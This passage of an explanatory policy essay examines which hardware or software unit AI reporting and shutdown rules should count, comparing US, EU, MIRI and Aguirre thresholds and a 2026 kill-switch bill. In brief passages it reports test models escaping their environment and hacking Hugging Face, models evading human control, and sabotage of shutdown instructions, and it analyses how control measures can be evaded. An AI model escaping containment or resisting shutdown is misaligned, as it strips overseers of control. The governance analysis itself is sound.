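# Defining the compute unit for AI reporting and emergency shutdown rules

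## What an inference instance is and why a rule needs a unit

Compute governance is the branch of AI policy that regulates AI through hardware. AI models run on accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic such models need, such as graphics processors (GPUs). A government can find and inspect chips far more easily than software. Rules of this type often include a reporting duty, which requires an operator to tell an authority how much AI computing it has or does, and a shutdown duty, which requires the operator to stop some of that computing in an emergency. Both duties need a unit, because an official who reads "40" in a filing has to know whether the operator means forty chips, forty servers or forty running copies of a model, and an engineer ordered to stop has to know what to switch off and how many there are.

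One candidate for the unit is the inference instance. Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. An inference instance is one complete set of the model's weights (its learned numbers), loaded on accelerators and able to answer requests, together with the hardware it occupies. Cloud engineers use almost the same definition. *Serving Models, Fast and Slow* (Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which has several Microsoft co-authors, defines a model instance as one instantiation of a model type that can serve requests, and adds that an instance of a large model may need more than one virtual machine.

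The best-known compute rules avoid the problem because they concern training. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compares the EU AI Act, a revoked US executive order and a non-statutory British code, and finds that all three regulate the trained model and place no obligation on inference.

### From a request to an answer

A model's weights are stored in a file. Before the model can answer requests, the operator's software copies that file into accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to the chips. Jaiswal and colleagues put this step at about ten minutes when the file comes from a repository in the same region, and about two hours when it comes from another region. The weights then stay in memory, and the software uses them to answer requests as they arrive.

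*Simulate Before You Scale* (2026) describes the path of a request. Admission control lets it in or holds it back, and a router then picks an instance, which processes the request in two phases. In prefill, the accelerators process all the prompt's tokens (word fragments) in parallel. In decode, they produce the answer one token at a time. Each decode step reads the key-value cache (KV cache), which stores intermediate results for every token so far.

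The KV cache shares accelerator memory with the weights. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) describes a 70-billion-parameter model whose cache uses roughly 320 KiB per token, so a single 128K-token prompt takes about 40 GiB. That is nearly a third of the memory needed for the weights of such a model, which take about 130 GiB at two bytes per parameter. This is why a model's minimum footprint (the fewest accelerators that can load and run it) differs from its serving footprint (the accelerators an operator groups into one working deployment), and a rule that counts hardware "per instance" has to specify which one it counts.

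Decoding for one user at a time would leave most of the chip idle, so the software processes many requests together. *Prefill-Decode Aggregation or Disaggregation?* (2025) describes continuous batching, in which requests join the batch as they start and leave as they finish. An instance in a busy service nearly always serves many users at once.

Some engineering practices make it unclear what counts as one instance. Operators may run prefill and decode on separate pools of machines and size each pool independently. Each machine group then holds its own loaded weights, but an answer needs one group from each pool. If two prefill groups feed five decode groups, an auditor could defend a count of seven instances, five, or even two. A request can also move between instances before it finishes. The scheduling system in *Llumnix* (2024) copies a request's KV cache to a second instance while the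 first is still computing, then resumes the request on the second, and the user sees one answer even though two instances worked on it.

### One model, three replicas, 600 conversations

An invented example shows how widely the possible counts differ. A firm offers one model and runs three replicas, which are instances of the same model that share its traffic. Each replica occupies one node, a server with eight accelerators. At noon, users have 600 conversations open, 200 on each replica. The firm also stores two backup copies of the weights in case the running ones fail. One customer is running an agent, a program that uses the model to carry out a task over many steps. The agent has divided its task among 40 sub-agents, which account for 40 of the 600 conversations.

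| What one counts | Number at noon | What changes the number |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 1 | The firm releases or retires a version |
| Copies of the weights | 5 (three loaded, two stored) | Someone copies or deletes a file |
| Instances (here, replicas) | 3 | The operator follows traffic up or down |
| Accelerators | 24 | The firm buys, rents or reassigns hardware |
| Conversations | 600 | Users come and go |
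| Agents | 1 or 40 | The customer's software starts or ends sub-agents |

Real services show the same divergence at scale. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) provides records from one inference platform for the year up to April 2026. Over those twelve months, 314,970 users sent 6.12 billion requests to 9,174 models on 875,921 serving instances. The number of models active on any one day peaked at somewhat more than 400, so an instance count means little without a date or period. The count also changes for reasons that a regulator may not care about. Over two months, the number of instances serving one popular model fell while requests held roughly steady, because the number of instances followed the volume of tokens. The platform lets customers deploy their own models, and more than half of the 9,174 were private, so a laboratory that serves a handful of models would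 probably have quite different ratios.

A conversation isn't tied to one instance either. Nixon and colleagues found that the router kept a user mostly on one instance when load was light, but spread the same user over many when load was heavy. The same issue arises for philosophers who ask what, if anything, in a language model could be a mind. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, distinguish the model, the physical instance (the hardware running the model) and the virtual instance (the model as it takes part in one conversation). They observe that one conversation may use several machines, while one GPU processes several conversations. A service may also switch models partway through a conversation. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, concludes that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to the conversation's memory thread, not to a piece of hardware.

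Lawyers face this difficulty when they try to assign blame. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a home assistant that launches seventeen copies of itself to fix an internet connection, and ask whether the result is one agent or eighteen. They raise the same question about California's SB 53, a law on frontier models. The law covers the risk that a model evades human control, but it does not specify how to attribute the evasion when the model runs as millions of instances.

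Some of the confusion comes from the word "instance". *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) uses it for the particular AI system that someone is dealing with, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) attaches identifiers to "agent instances". Both meanings are closer to the conversation or the agent than to the hardware. From here on, "instance" means a loaded set of weights and the machines it runs on.

### Totals, rates and H100-equivalents

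FLOP measures the total number of arithmetic operations done, while FLOP/s measures the rate at which hardware can do them. The total is the rate multiplied by the number of chips and the running time. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of an NVIDIA A100, an accelerator rated at 312 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, which would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that rate.

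The total compute used to train a model is fixed once training ends. Suppose a model took 10^26 FLOP to train, which 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips could supply in about 117 days at full rated speed. That total stays the same whether the developer deletes the weights, runs the model on three nodes, or runs it on three thousand.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, treats the number of copies that can run at once as a quantity of its own, because it governs how much a new model can do in the world on the day it is ready. He cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the chips used to train a frontier model could then run "millions" of copies. The number depends heavily on how much computing each task uses. If every task takes a hundred times more, the same chips support a hundredth of the copies. ("Copies" here is closer to parallel workers than to instances,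 since a single instance serves many requests at once.)

Hardware is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100, set at 990 TFLOP/s (trillion operations per second) in 16-bit arithmetic. An A100 counts as about 0.32. The 24 accelerators in the invented example would count as 24 H100-equivalents if they were H100s and 7.6 if they were A100s. The measure is useful mainly because it lets an authority add up different kinds of chips, but it covers only arithmetic. Decode is memory-bound (*Simulate Before You Scale*), so two sites with equal H100-equivalents may generate text at different speeds. The measure also doesn't show whether a given model fits in memory. Heim and Koessler distinguish the two kinds of threshold: a limit on a cluster's operations per second applies to possessing machines, which their owner can use for training or deployment.

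### The candidate units

From small to large, the hardware units a rule might name are these:

- The chip, a single accelerator. It is a discrete object that someone bought, though a large model needs several.
- The node, one server, commonly with eight accelerators. In edge deployment, where a model runs on the user's own equipment, a laptop or phone takes its place.
- The instance, as defined above.
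- The cluster, a set of accelerators with a network fast enough for them to work on one job. How fast, and how far apart, is a matter of definition.
- The facility, a building or campus with an address and a power supply. It may house many operators.

Two other possible units, the account and the model, are not hardware. The account is the relationship through which a customer rents machines or sends requests, and any number of agents can act through one account. The model is the weights, wherever they are. Heim and Koessler also include the source code in "model" and reserve "system" for everything built around the model.

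A chip or a building exists whether or not anyone runs a model there, but an instance exists only from when software loads the weights until it frees the memory. Its boundary therefore depends on a setting that the operator controls. Jaiswal and colleagues assume that each virtual machine belongs to exactly one instance, which keeps the boundary clear. But Nixon and colleagues suggest that operators could place several little-used models on shared GPUs, and then the same chip would belong to two or three instances.

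### Five tests for a unit

The five working criteria below for choosing among these units have no official standing. The first four adapt features that Heim and Koessler praise in training compute as a regulatory metric. The fifth is added because their metric is meant to identify models for scrutiny, and a training compute total is not something that can be shut down.

1. An operator can count it. Two competent engineers looking at the same machines should arrive at the same number. Chips do well here. Agents do badly, as the choice between 1 and 40 shows.
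2. An outsider can check it. Heim and Koessler value the fact that a cloud provider can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's secrets. An inspector can likewise count servers in a hall, but needs the operator's software records to see how those servers divide into instances.
3. It is hard to split to escape a threshold. Ord notes that inference spreads over several sites much more easily than training does, which weakens any limit set per cluster or per building. An instance has a floor, because the weights must fit somewhere. Yet an operator can run a hundred small instances, each under the limit, unless the authority adds them up.
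4. It tracks what the system can do. No hardware unit does this well. By Ord's rough rule, each tenfold increase in inference computing is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training, so a model trained on 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference could perform like one trained on nearly 10^27. The chips and the weights are the same in both uses.
5. Stopping it stops the system. Nothing that remains can carry on the work or bring it back.

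### Why reporting and shutdown pull apart

Ansari sorts governance mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) uses the same division for mechanisms built into chips, where monitoring means detecting what computing is used for, verification means proving that claims of compliance are true, and enforcement means constraining or penalising those who do not comply. Reporting belongs to monitoring and verification, while shutdown is a form of enforcement and fails in different ways from reporting.

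A report is a number that an operator produces on a schedule and an official compares with a threshold. It fails when the operator cannot produce the number consistently, when nobody can check it, or when the operator can fall out of scope by splitting its hardware. A reporting unit therefore most needs to be countable, checkable by outsiders and resistant to splitting. A loose connection to capability is tolerable. Heim and Koessler argue that cruder proxies for risk should be paired with less burdensome and more reversible obligations, and reporting is among the mildest. Small errors also do little harm. If the firm in the example declares 23 accelerators instead of 24, the authority still has a fair picture.

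An order to stop has no such margin. If it reaches two of the firm's three replicas, the router can send the traffic to the third, and the service continues more slowly. Even if it reaches all three, the two stored backups remain. The firm's control plane, the software that starts and stops instances and routes traffic to them, may also start replacements automatically, because operators set a minimum number of instances so that the service survives a failure. Based on Jaiswal and colleagues' timings, a replacement could be answering requests in about ten minutes. A unit for shutdown therefore has to include everything that could continue or restart the work, even if nobody can count it exactly beforehand.

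A shutdown can also reach too far. Cutting power to the building would certainly stop the three replicas, but it would also stop whatever other tenants run there. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* compares agent identifiers to the process numbers in an operating system, which let an administrator act on one program and leave the rest alone. With such identifiers, the firm could instead end only the research agent's 40 conversations, without disturbing the other 560 users. That would be enough if the customer's instructions had caused the problem, but if the fault lay in the weights, all three replicas would still have it.

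## Units written into reporting rules and proposals

Rules and proposals that define a unit of AI computing mostly use one of two. Some use the trained model, measured by the total arithmetic done to train it. Others use the cluster, measured by how fast it can compute. None of those below uses the running instance, although one comes close.

### The 2023 executive order and the 2024 proposed rule

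President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, printed in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal, used both units. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences), and on any computing cluster above a certain size. Until the Secretary set other conditions, a set of machines counted as such a cluster if it passed three tests:

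- The machines stood in a single data centre.
- Networking of over 100 Gbit/s connected them "transitively". If machine A has such a link to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the cluster even though A and C have no direct link.
- Their theoretical maximum capacity for training AI was 10^20 operations per second.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster had to report its existence, its location and its total computing power. The test was what the hardware could do, so a company that used a qualifying cluster only to answer users' requests would also have had to report it. The order therefore covered inference hardware, but only at enormous scale. The invented firm with 24 accelerators would have needed about 4,200 times as many to qualify.

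The order used another set of units for foreign customers of US cloud companies. Cloud companies would have to report each training run of a large model by a foreign person, and their foreign resellers would have to verify who held each account and keep records of names, means of payment and internet addresses.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to turn these duties into a regular filing (Federal Register, 2024). The rule kept the cluster definition's figure of 10^20 operations per second, but raised the network speed from 100 to 300 Gbit/s and removed the wording about a single data centre. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives 300 Gbit/s for the executive order as well, but the order's figure is 100.

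One of the two changes widens coverage and the other narrows it. Suppose an operator has two campuses with 60,000 H100 chips each and a very fast link between them. The operator has no cluster to report under the order, because neither campus reaches 10^20 on its own and the two are not in a single data centre. Under the proposal, they could form one cluster of about 1.2 × 10^20. Suppose another operator has 120,000 H100s in one hall, linked at 200 Gbit/s. The order would have covered that hall, but the proposal would not. This second case is probably rare, since Rahman puts the standard connection in a modern data centre at 400 Gbit/s or more.

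The first case is also less certain because the proposal's regulatory text requires "data center networking" but doesn't include the phrase in its list of definitions. An operator could argue that it doesn't cover a cable between two cities. The bureau's summary of the threshold in the same document leaves out the words "data center". A test based on buildings lets an inspector see the unit's boundaries from the street, but operators can get around it by splitting their hardware between buildings. A network test closes that loophole but requires someone who can read the network diagram.

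The proposal defined how to count operations more precisely than the order did. It excluded sparsity, a mode in which chips skip calculations involving zeros, because makers can use it to advertise higher speeds. It also counted one multiply-and-add as two operations. But neither text specified the number format, so two competent engineers could report different figures for the same facility. An H100 works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the same threshold is about 101,000 H100s when measured at 16-bit speed and 50,500 at 8-bit speed.

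A company above either threshold, or planning to cross one within six months, would have notified the bureau every quarter by email. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The questions would have covered four topics: training activities and the security around them, who owns and possesses the model weights, the results of safety testing, and anything else bearing on safety or national security. None of these topics specifically covers how many copies of a model are running or where. The closest is the second, which covers only who holds the weights. The rule left out running copies because its stated purpose was to identify which companies were developing powerful models, or had the hardware to do so, so that the bureau could judge what the defence industry could rely on.

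A later order revoked this one on 20 January 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code. Within days a further order, published in the Federal Register (2025), told officials to review everything that agencies had done under the revoked order. The U.S. Department of Commerce had proposed its *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) to carry out that order. The policy database AGORA lists the proposal as not finalised, based on a copy from November 2024. These records do not show whether the department formally withdrew it.

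### Training totals in Europe and California

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Providers of these models have additional duties, including safety evaluations and adversarial testing. The Act has no comparable threshold for computing clusters. California's SB 53 applies to developers who train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. Both figures measure total computation, so neither can be converted into a number of chips.

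The US order's cluster clause applied to large installations whatever they were running, so Ansari's description of existing thresholds as "silent" on inference needs qualifying for that order. The comparison behind the description lists only the order's training threshold.

The European case is more open. Ansari's word "silent" describes what triggers a duty, which in the Act is the total computing used for training. A provider that has crossed that threshold must then document the model, and the EU's code of practice includes a form for this. If the form has a question about the computing used for inference, Ansari's claim would need qualifying with respect to disclosure. The unit would still be the trained model, with inference described as one of its properties. Ansari also notes that the Act covers systems a company deploys only internally, with narrow exceptions, but that nobody has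 worked out what this means in practice for inference.

### Aguirre's limit on the speed of inference

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes that governments prevent superintelligence with two caps, one of 10^27 FLOP on the total computing behind any AI output and one of 10^20 FLOP/s on the rate at which a system computes while it runs. The second cap is included because a model's speed, as well as its ability, can make it dangerous. Anthony Aguirre is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

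Oversight would begin at a lower pair of thresholds, with companies reporting the computing used to train and operate any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. Hardware in a fast-linked cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would also need regular permission from a remote "governor", which would receive data on the cluster's activity. The governor could license a fixed amount of computing at a time and turn a model off by withholding the next licence. Reporting would start with good-faith quarterly estimates and move in later phases to cryptographic proof of the computing, attached to each output.

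Aguirre is the only one of these drafters to define how to measure inference. He defines "output compute" as the sum of all computations that could have changed a given output, including the training of every model involved. The inference rate is the computing that goes into the next output, divided by the time between that output and the one before it. For a single model running steadily, he adds, the rate is roughly the speed of the cluster that does the inference.

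In the hypothetical firm, the customer's research agent combines the work of 40 sub-agents into one answer. The full definition counts the computing of all 40 toward that answer, wherever they ran, and excludes the computing spent on the other 560 conversations, so the unit is roughly a task. Under the approximation, the unit is the hardware, which is close to an instance. The firm's three replicas together run at 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about a fortieth of the reporting threshold, so the choice of definition makes no difference to them.

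The choice of unit could decide whether a large provider's service is legal. Suppose a company runs one popular model on 200,000 H100s for millions of unrelated users. If the cap applies to each chain of connected outputs, every user is far below it, but if it applies to the model as a whole, the company is at twice the limit. Aguirre's wording supports both readings. He describes the limit in one place as applying to an AI system "of connected neural networks and other software", but in his table of risk tiers he applies it to "any model" that exceeds 10^20 FLOP/s. The aim of stopping a single system from thinking too fast favours a cap on each chain. A cap on the whole model would be much easier to audit, because a regulator would need only an inventory of machines and a record of which model they run.

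Number formats are a problem here too. Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s, or about 100 of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips. The H100 figure fits 16-bit arithmetic. The B200 figure implies 10^16 operations per second per chip, which is more than four times the 16-bit speed that Rahman lists for chips of that generation and would make sense only for numbers with far fewer bits.

### MIRI's covered chip cluster

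The lowest threshold comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. Its draft agreement, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the proposed limit. Running existing models would stay legal. To enforce these limits, the coalition behind the agreement would therefore have to find most of the world's AI chips and check whether each one is training new models or running existing ones.

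The chips it must find first are those in a covered chip cluster. The version of the treaty on If Anyone Builds It, a website that accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, defines this as "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity. Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

- They are in the same place.
- The bandwidth between their servers, added together, exceeds 25 Gbit/s.
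- They are networked to perform workloads together.

Any one of the conditions is enough, whereas the US order required both co-location and fast networking. A hall full of chips is therefore in scope even if its cables are slow, as are chips spread over several sites if the links are fast. Read literally, the words "any set" would also cover seventeen unconnected H100s in seventeen cities, which would make the network conditions pointless. The commentary on If Anyone Builds It refers to sets of interconnected chips, which is presumably what the drafters meant.

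MIRI's draft also expresses the H100-equivalent in "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores 15,840 with either 16-bit numbers (990 × 16) or 8-bit numbers (1,980 × 8), so the draft avoids the factor-of-two ambiguity over number format in the American texts.

One of the draft's examples is three servers with eight H100s each in the same building, which exactly matches the invented firm. Two such servers would not be covered, because they have 16 H100s and the threshold is "greater than 16", but three are covered, even though the firm's servers are separate replicas that never exchange data. If the firm moved one server to another city, the answer would depend on the other two conditions. The link between the sites might be slower than 25 Gbit/s. Whether three replicas behind one router "perform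 workloads together" is open to interpretation, because they share a service but no single computation. An instance count would be three whether or not the server moved.

The owner of a cluster above the threshold would have to register it and accept monitoring, and might have to move a small cluster into a larger facility and use it remotely. The commentary adds that gathering chips in declared places lets inspectors confirm that unsafe ones are switched off, and would make it easier to destroy the chips if a state persisted in breaking the treaty. The drafters therefore meant the unit to support both reporting and shutdown.

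The drafters give several reasons for 16. The most precise is a calculation of training time. Sixteen H100s using 8-bit numbers at half their rated speed would need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, so someone with a small undeclared set could cross the monitored threshold in about a week but would find the prohibited one impractical. The second reason is that few people own 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so nobody would cross the line by accident. The third is the difficulty of searching. According to the commentary, data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too, but it is unclear whether those with 1,000 are, and the search would probably become quite difficult below 100. The drafters chose 16 partly because lower limits looked unenforceable, though they accept that the treaty's technical body might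 have to lower it, perhaps to 8.

### The memory amendment

In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* announced that the definition now also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the combined memory of 16 H100s.

The reason was that a developer could avoid the threshold by dividing its hardware into many small sites, each under 16 H100-equivalents. Older methods of training a large model need very fast connections between all the chips, so the drafters had chosen 25 Gbit/s, a speed below what AI hardware uses and above almost any internet connection outside a data centre. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a number of steps before exchanging compressed corrections with the others, and an ordinary internet connection may be enough for that.

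The original definition already prohibited this, because it counted chips networked to perform workloads together as a cluster, however slow the network. But violations were hard to prove. An inspector who found one small site would see a legal number of chips, and the owner could deny any connection with the other sites. Inspectors can check a clause about memory by reading the labels on the chips, whereas a clause about what machines do together requires them to know how the machines are used.

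Rahman, who works at MIRI, built the simulation behind the change. It extrapolates efficiency losses measured in published experiments with this kind of training to larger models and many more sites. It showed that earlier cluster definitions shared a weakness because they counted only computing speed. A site built from chips with a lot of memory for their speed can hold and train a much larger model while staying under a speed limit. The memory clause cuts the largest model that fits on one unregistered site from about 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. The developer must then either train a smaller model for longer than is efficient or split one model over several sites, which wastes computing in a different way.

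MIRI's announcement estimates that a memory line would nearly double the cost of evasion and require five times as many sites. Rahman's full paper, published a month later, keeps the factor of five but puts the added cost at roughly 50 per cent. Rahman acknowledges that such figures are weak. The main efficiency factors come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies in training at once, and the simulation extrapolates from these by a factor of 10 to 300 in model size and up to 250 in the number of copies. It also assumes that the developer has ample training data and is willing to train for up to two years. One later real run, with about 72 billion parameters, came out somewhat better than the simulation had assumed, which suggests that the method is at least not wildly optimistic at that scale. The claim that a memory line makes evasion harder is much safer than any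 particular number. Rahman doesn't claim that it makes evasion impossible. The additional sites require more purchases and technicians, which gives whistleblowers and inspectors more chances to expose the operation.

MIRI added the memory clause because of training, but it also moves the definition towards what matters for inference. A threshold in H100-equivalents alone ignored whether a model's weights would fit in memory. Rahman lists "cloud inference instances" among the things that fall well below the new threshold. That can be true only of an instance counted by itself, because the co-location clause adds up every chip in the building, and most cloud instances run in buildings with thousands of chips. It would take an engineering calculation to tell whether a large model's instance stays below the threshold even when counted by itself.

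With each hardware generation, it also takes fewer chips to reach either part of the threshold. Rahman describes pods of newer NVIDIA chips, each with 192 GB of memory and 2.25 times the H100's nominal 16-bit speed of 1,000 TFLOP/s. A single server with eight of these chips would have about 18 H100-equivalents and 1,536 GB, making it a covered cluster by both measures. Aguirre expects the same to happen with his own limits and warns that they could eventually apply to individual chips.

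### Why the lines are so far apart

In a common unit the hardware thresholds look like this, assuming 16-bit arithmetic throughout.

| Text | What it measures | Line | H100-equivalents | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Machines in one data centre, linked at over 100 Gbit/s | 10^20 operations per second | about 101,000 | The owner reports existence, location and total power |
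| Commerce Department proposal | Machines linked at over 300 Gbit/s | 10^20 operations per second | about 101,000 | The owner notifies quarterly and answers questions |
| Aguirre, upper limit | The rate behind a model's outputs | 10^20 FLOP/s | about 101,000 | Prohibition |
| Aguirre, lower line | A model in operation, or a fast-linked cluster | 10^18 FLOP/s | about 1,010 | Reporting, and permission from a governor |
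| MIRI | Chips in one place or networked | 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or 1,280 GB | 16 | Registration and monitoring |

The highest threshold is about 6,300 times the lowest. Most of that gap comes from how long a cluster exactly at each threshold would take to reach the training total its drafters cared about. Under the executive order, it would take just under 12 days, since 10^20 operations per second reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds. It would take about 116 days to reach 10^25 at Aguirre's lower threshold, and two years to reach 10^24 at MIRI's. The executive order's drafters wanted a list of the few sites that could produce frontier models quickly. Aguirre wants warning of any site that could become one within months, and MIRI wants to leave no unregistered cluster able to do prohibited training in a practical time.

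The executive order's cluster threshold therefore could not have served as a check on its model threshold. As calculated earlier, 10,000 H100s can supply 10^26 FLOP in about 117 days, but the reporting duty for clusters began at ten times that much hardware. The government would have depended on the developer to declare the training run.

The identical figures for the executive order and Aguirre's upper limit are also misleading because the same number triggers different rules and measures different things. The order required owners to report machines in a building once their capacity reached 10^20, whether or not they were in use. Aguirre's proposal would make it illegal to run a model at 10^20 or above, counting only the computing actually done. An owner running fifty different models on 150,000 H100s would have had to report one cluster under the order, but each of those models could be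 legal under Aguirre's cap.

### Compute as a proxy for risk

Sara Hooker disputes the assumption behind all these thresholds, that the amount of computing is a useful indicator of danger. In Ansari's summary, she argues that the relation between training compute and risk is neither stable nor monotonic, so more compute does not reliably mean more risk, and that thresholds overlook how people use a model once it exists. Pistillo and Villalobos, whom Ansari also cites, list four ways a developer can get frontier abilities from a model below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, or using unusually large amounts of computing for inference.

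Toby Ord argues that inference scaling undermines training thresholds. He roughly estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold would need about 27 times the usual inference to match one trained at the threshold. That would be far too expensive for a chat service, but it might be affordable for a few valuable tasks. If a customer rather than the developer pays for the additional inference, nobody has broken a rule, because the developer had nothing to report and the customer did no training.

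Defenders of thresholds mostly concede some inaccuracy but argue that thresholds are still useful. Pistillo and colleagues, in other work that Ansari describes, want to keep them as a practical tool alongside capability tests and monitoring after release. Erben and colleagues propose a method for measuring cumulative training compute under the EU Act and updating the threshold as techniques improve, but they limit it to training and leave enforcement for inference as an open problem. Ansari similarly treats thresholds as a first screen that cannot govern what happens after training. Heim and Koessler use the same reasoning to justify pairing a crude proxy with a mild duty.

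The defence works for the European threshold insofar as the threshold selects models for closer examination. It doesn't answer Ord's objection, because the threshold never selects a model that gains its abilities through heavy use after release. Aguirre's rate limit does answer the objection in principle, since it counts the computing that training totals leave out. Aguirre concedes that compute is a crude proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and he adds strict legal liability for the most dangerous systems. But his limit requires someone to decide which computations belong to one system, which is harder to establish than how many chips a company owns.

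The objection about risk applies less to MIRI's cluster line, because nobody claims that 17 H100s are dangerous in themselves. The line marks the amount of hardware below which prohibited training takes too long. Its weakness is the assumption that dangerous work needs concentrated hardware. The sceptic Mueller argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control of distributed computing infrastructure, which he thinks is unrealistic at best. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls his position the strongest in the literature. It does not go that far, but warns that if distributed training keeps improving, authorities could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier training runs physically. The memory amendment addresses one version of that problem, but it works only as long as someone can keep track of the chips.

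The drafters' choices are good evidence that they believed an operator could count chips, their rated speed, their memory, the links between them and the arithmetic used in a training run. Only experience with filings can establish whether two operators would apply those definitions the same way. The Commerce Department's bureau sent a mandatory survey to AI developers in January 2024, but eight months later it still estimated that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded its thresholds. The order was revoked before any quarterly filings could narrow that range.

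## What shutdown laws and bills order to be stopped

Reporting thresholds specify link speeds, operations per second and, in MIRI's case, gigabytes of memory. Shutdown rules are much vaguer about hardware. MIRI's treaty applies its reporting and shutdown duties to the same cluster of chips, but the other shutdown rules mostly name a model or an "AI system", require a company to be able to stop it, and leave the company to work out which machines that involves. The most detailed example is an American bill that has not become law.

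### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lieu's office published a version of the bill dated 13 July, and the introduced text may differ in detail.

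The bill would give its powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, and two definitions set their scope. A "covered technology" is an AI system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud prices. A "covered entity" is a company that meets three conditions:

- It operates a covered technology, or a system that incorporates one.
- It makes that technology available to third parties through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar.
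- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

A company that offers the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

Like the training thresholds, the bill therefore identifies a system by what went into making it, but it measures dollars instead of operations. The amount of compute needed to reach the threshold thus changes with prices. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour (an assumed figure), $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or at most 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP at full rated speed. If the price halves, the same money buys twice as much compute, and a model that cost $150 million to develop at the old price would fall below the threshold at the new one. The Secretary could correct for this, because the bill requires an annual update of both definitions.

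The bill uses the word "hardware" once, in its definition of an "artificial intelligence system", which includes any system, software, hardware or tool that operates autonomously by using AI. That describes a machine controlled by an AI, such as a robot, more naturally than the chips in a data centre.

Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to issue a rule requiring each covered entity to maintain four technical abilities. The bill defines none of them. The hypothetical firm described earlier, with three replicas, two stored copies and one customer running 40 sub-agents, is far too small for the bill to cover, but applying the bill to it shows how much the possible readings differ.

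| Required ability | The least it could mean | The most it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Stop inference | The three replicas stop answering but keep the weights loaded | Every copy the firm runs anywhere stops, including test and internal ones |
| Terminate user access | Customers can no longer reach the model | Staff and partner companies lose access too |
| Suspend an account, user or "use pattern" | One customer's 40 conversations end | Everyone who uses sub-agents in a similar way loses access |
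| Shut down | The three replicas unload the weights | The control plane also cannot start new replicas, and nobody can load the stored copies |

Courts usually assume that different words in one list mean different things, so "shut down" ought to mean something other than "stop inference". After an emergency order, the company must preserve the model's weights, so shutting down cannot mean deleting the model, and the backups also survive. The term could still cover a range of end states. At one end, the replicas sit idle with the weights still in memory and can resume as soon as the router sends them a request. At the other, no weights are loaded and nobody can load them without permission. A replica that has unloaded its weights but could reload them within minutes falls in between.

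### Throttling, orders and audits

When writing the rule, the Secretary must also consider requiring graduated measures for cases where there is credible evidence of risk. A company might have to throttle the system's "inference rate", its users' access or its "compute allocation". It might also have to disable one capability, or move operations that depend on the system to a backup or an earlier version. The sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026), presents throttling as an ability that developers would have to maintain, but the bill only requires the Secretary to consider it.

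Of the bill's terms, inference rate and compute allocation come closest to a quantity of hardware. The rate could mean requests, tokens or arithmetic operations per second. An order to cut compute allocation by two-thirds would be easier to check, because the invented firm would go from 24 accelerators to 8. Output would probably fall by less than two-thirds if the remaining replica had spare capacity. An inspector has to know where to look to confirm any shutdown, but to confirm a partial one, the inspector also has to know how much was running before. The bill doesn't require anyone to record that amount. Its only regular reporting duty is for incidents, which a company must report within 15 days of learning about them.

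The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
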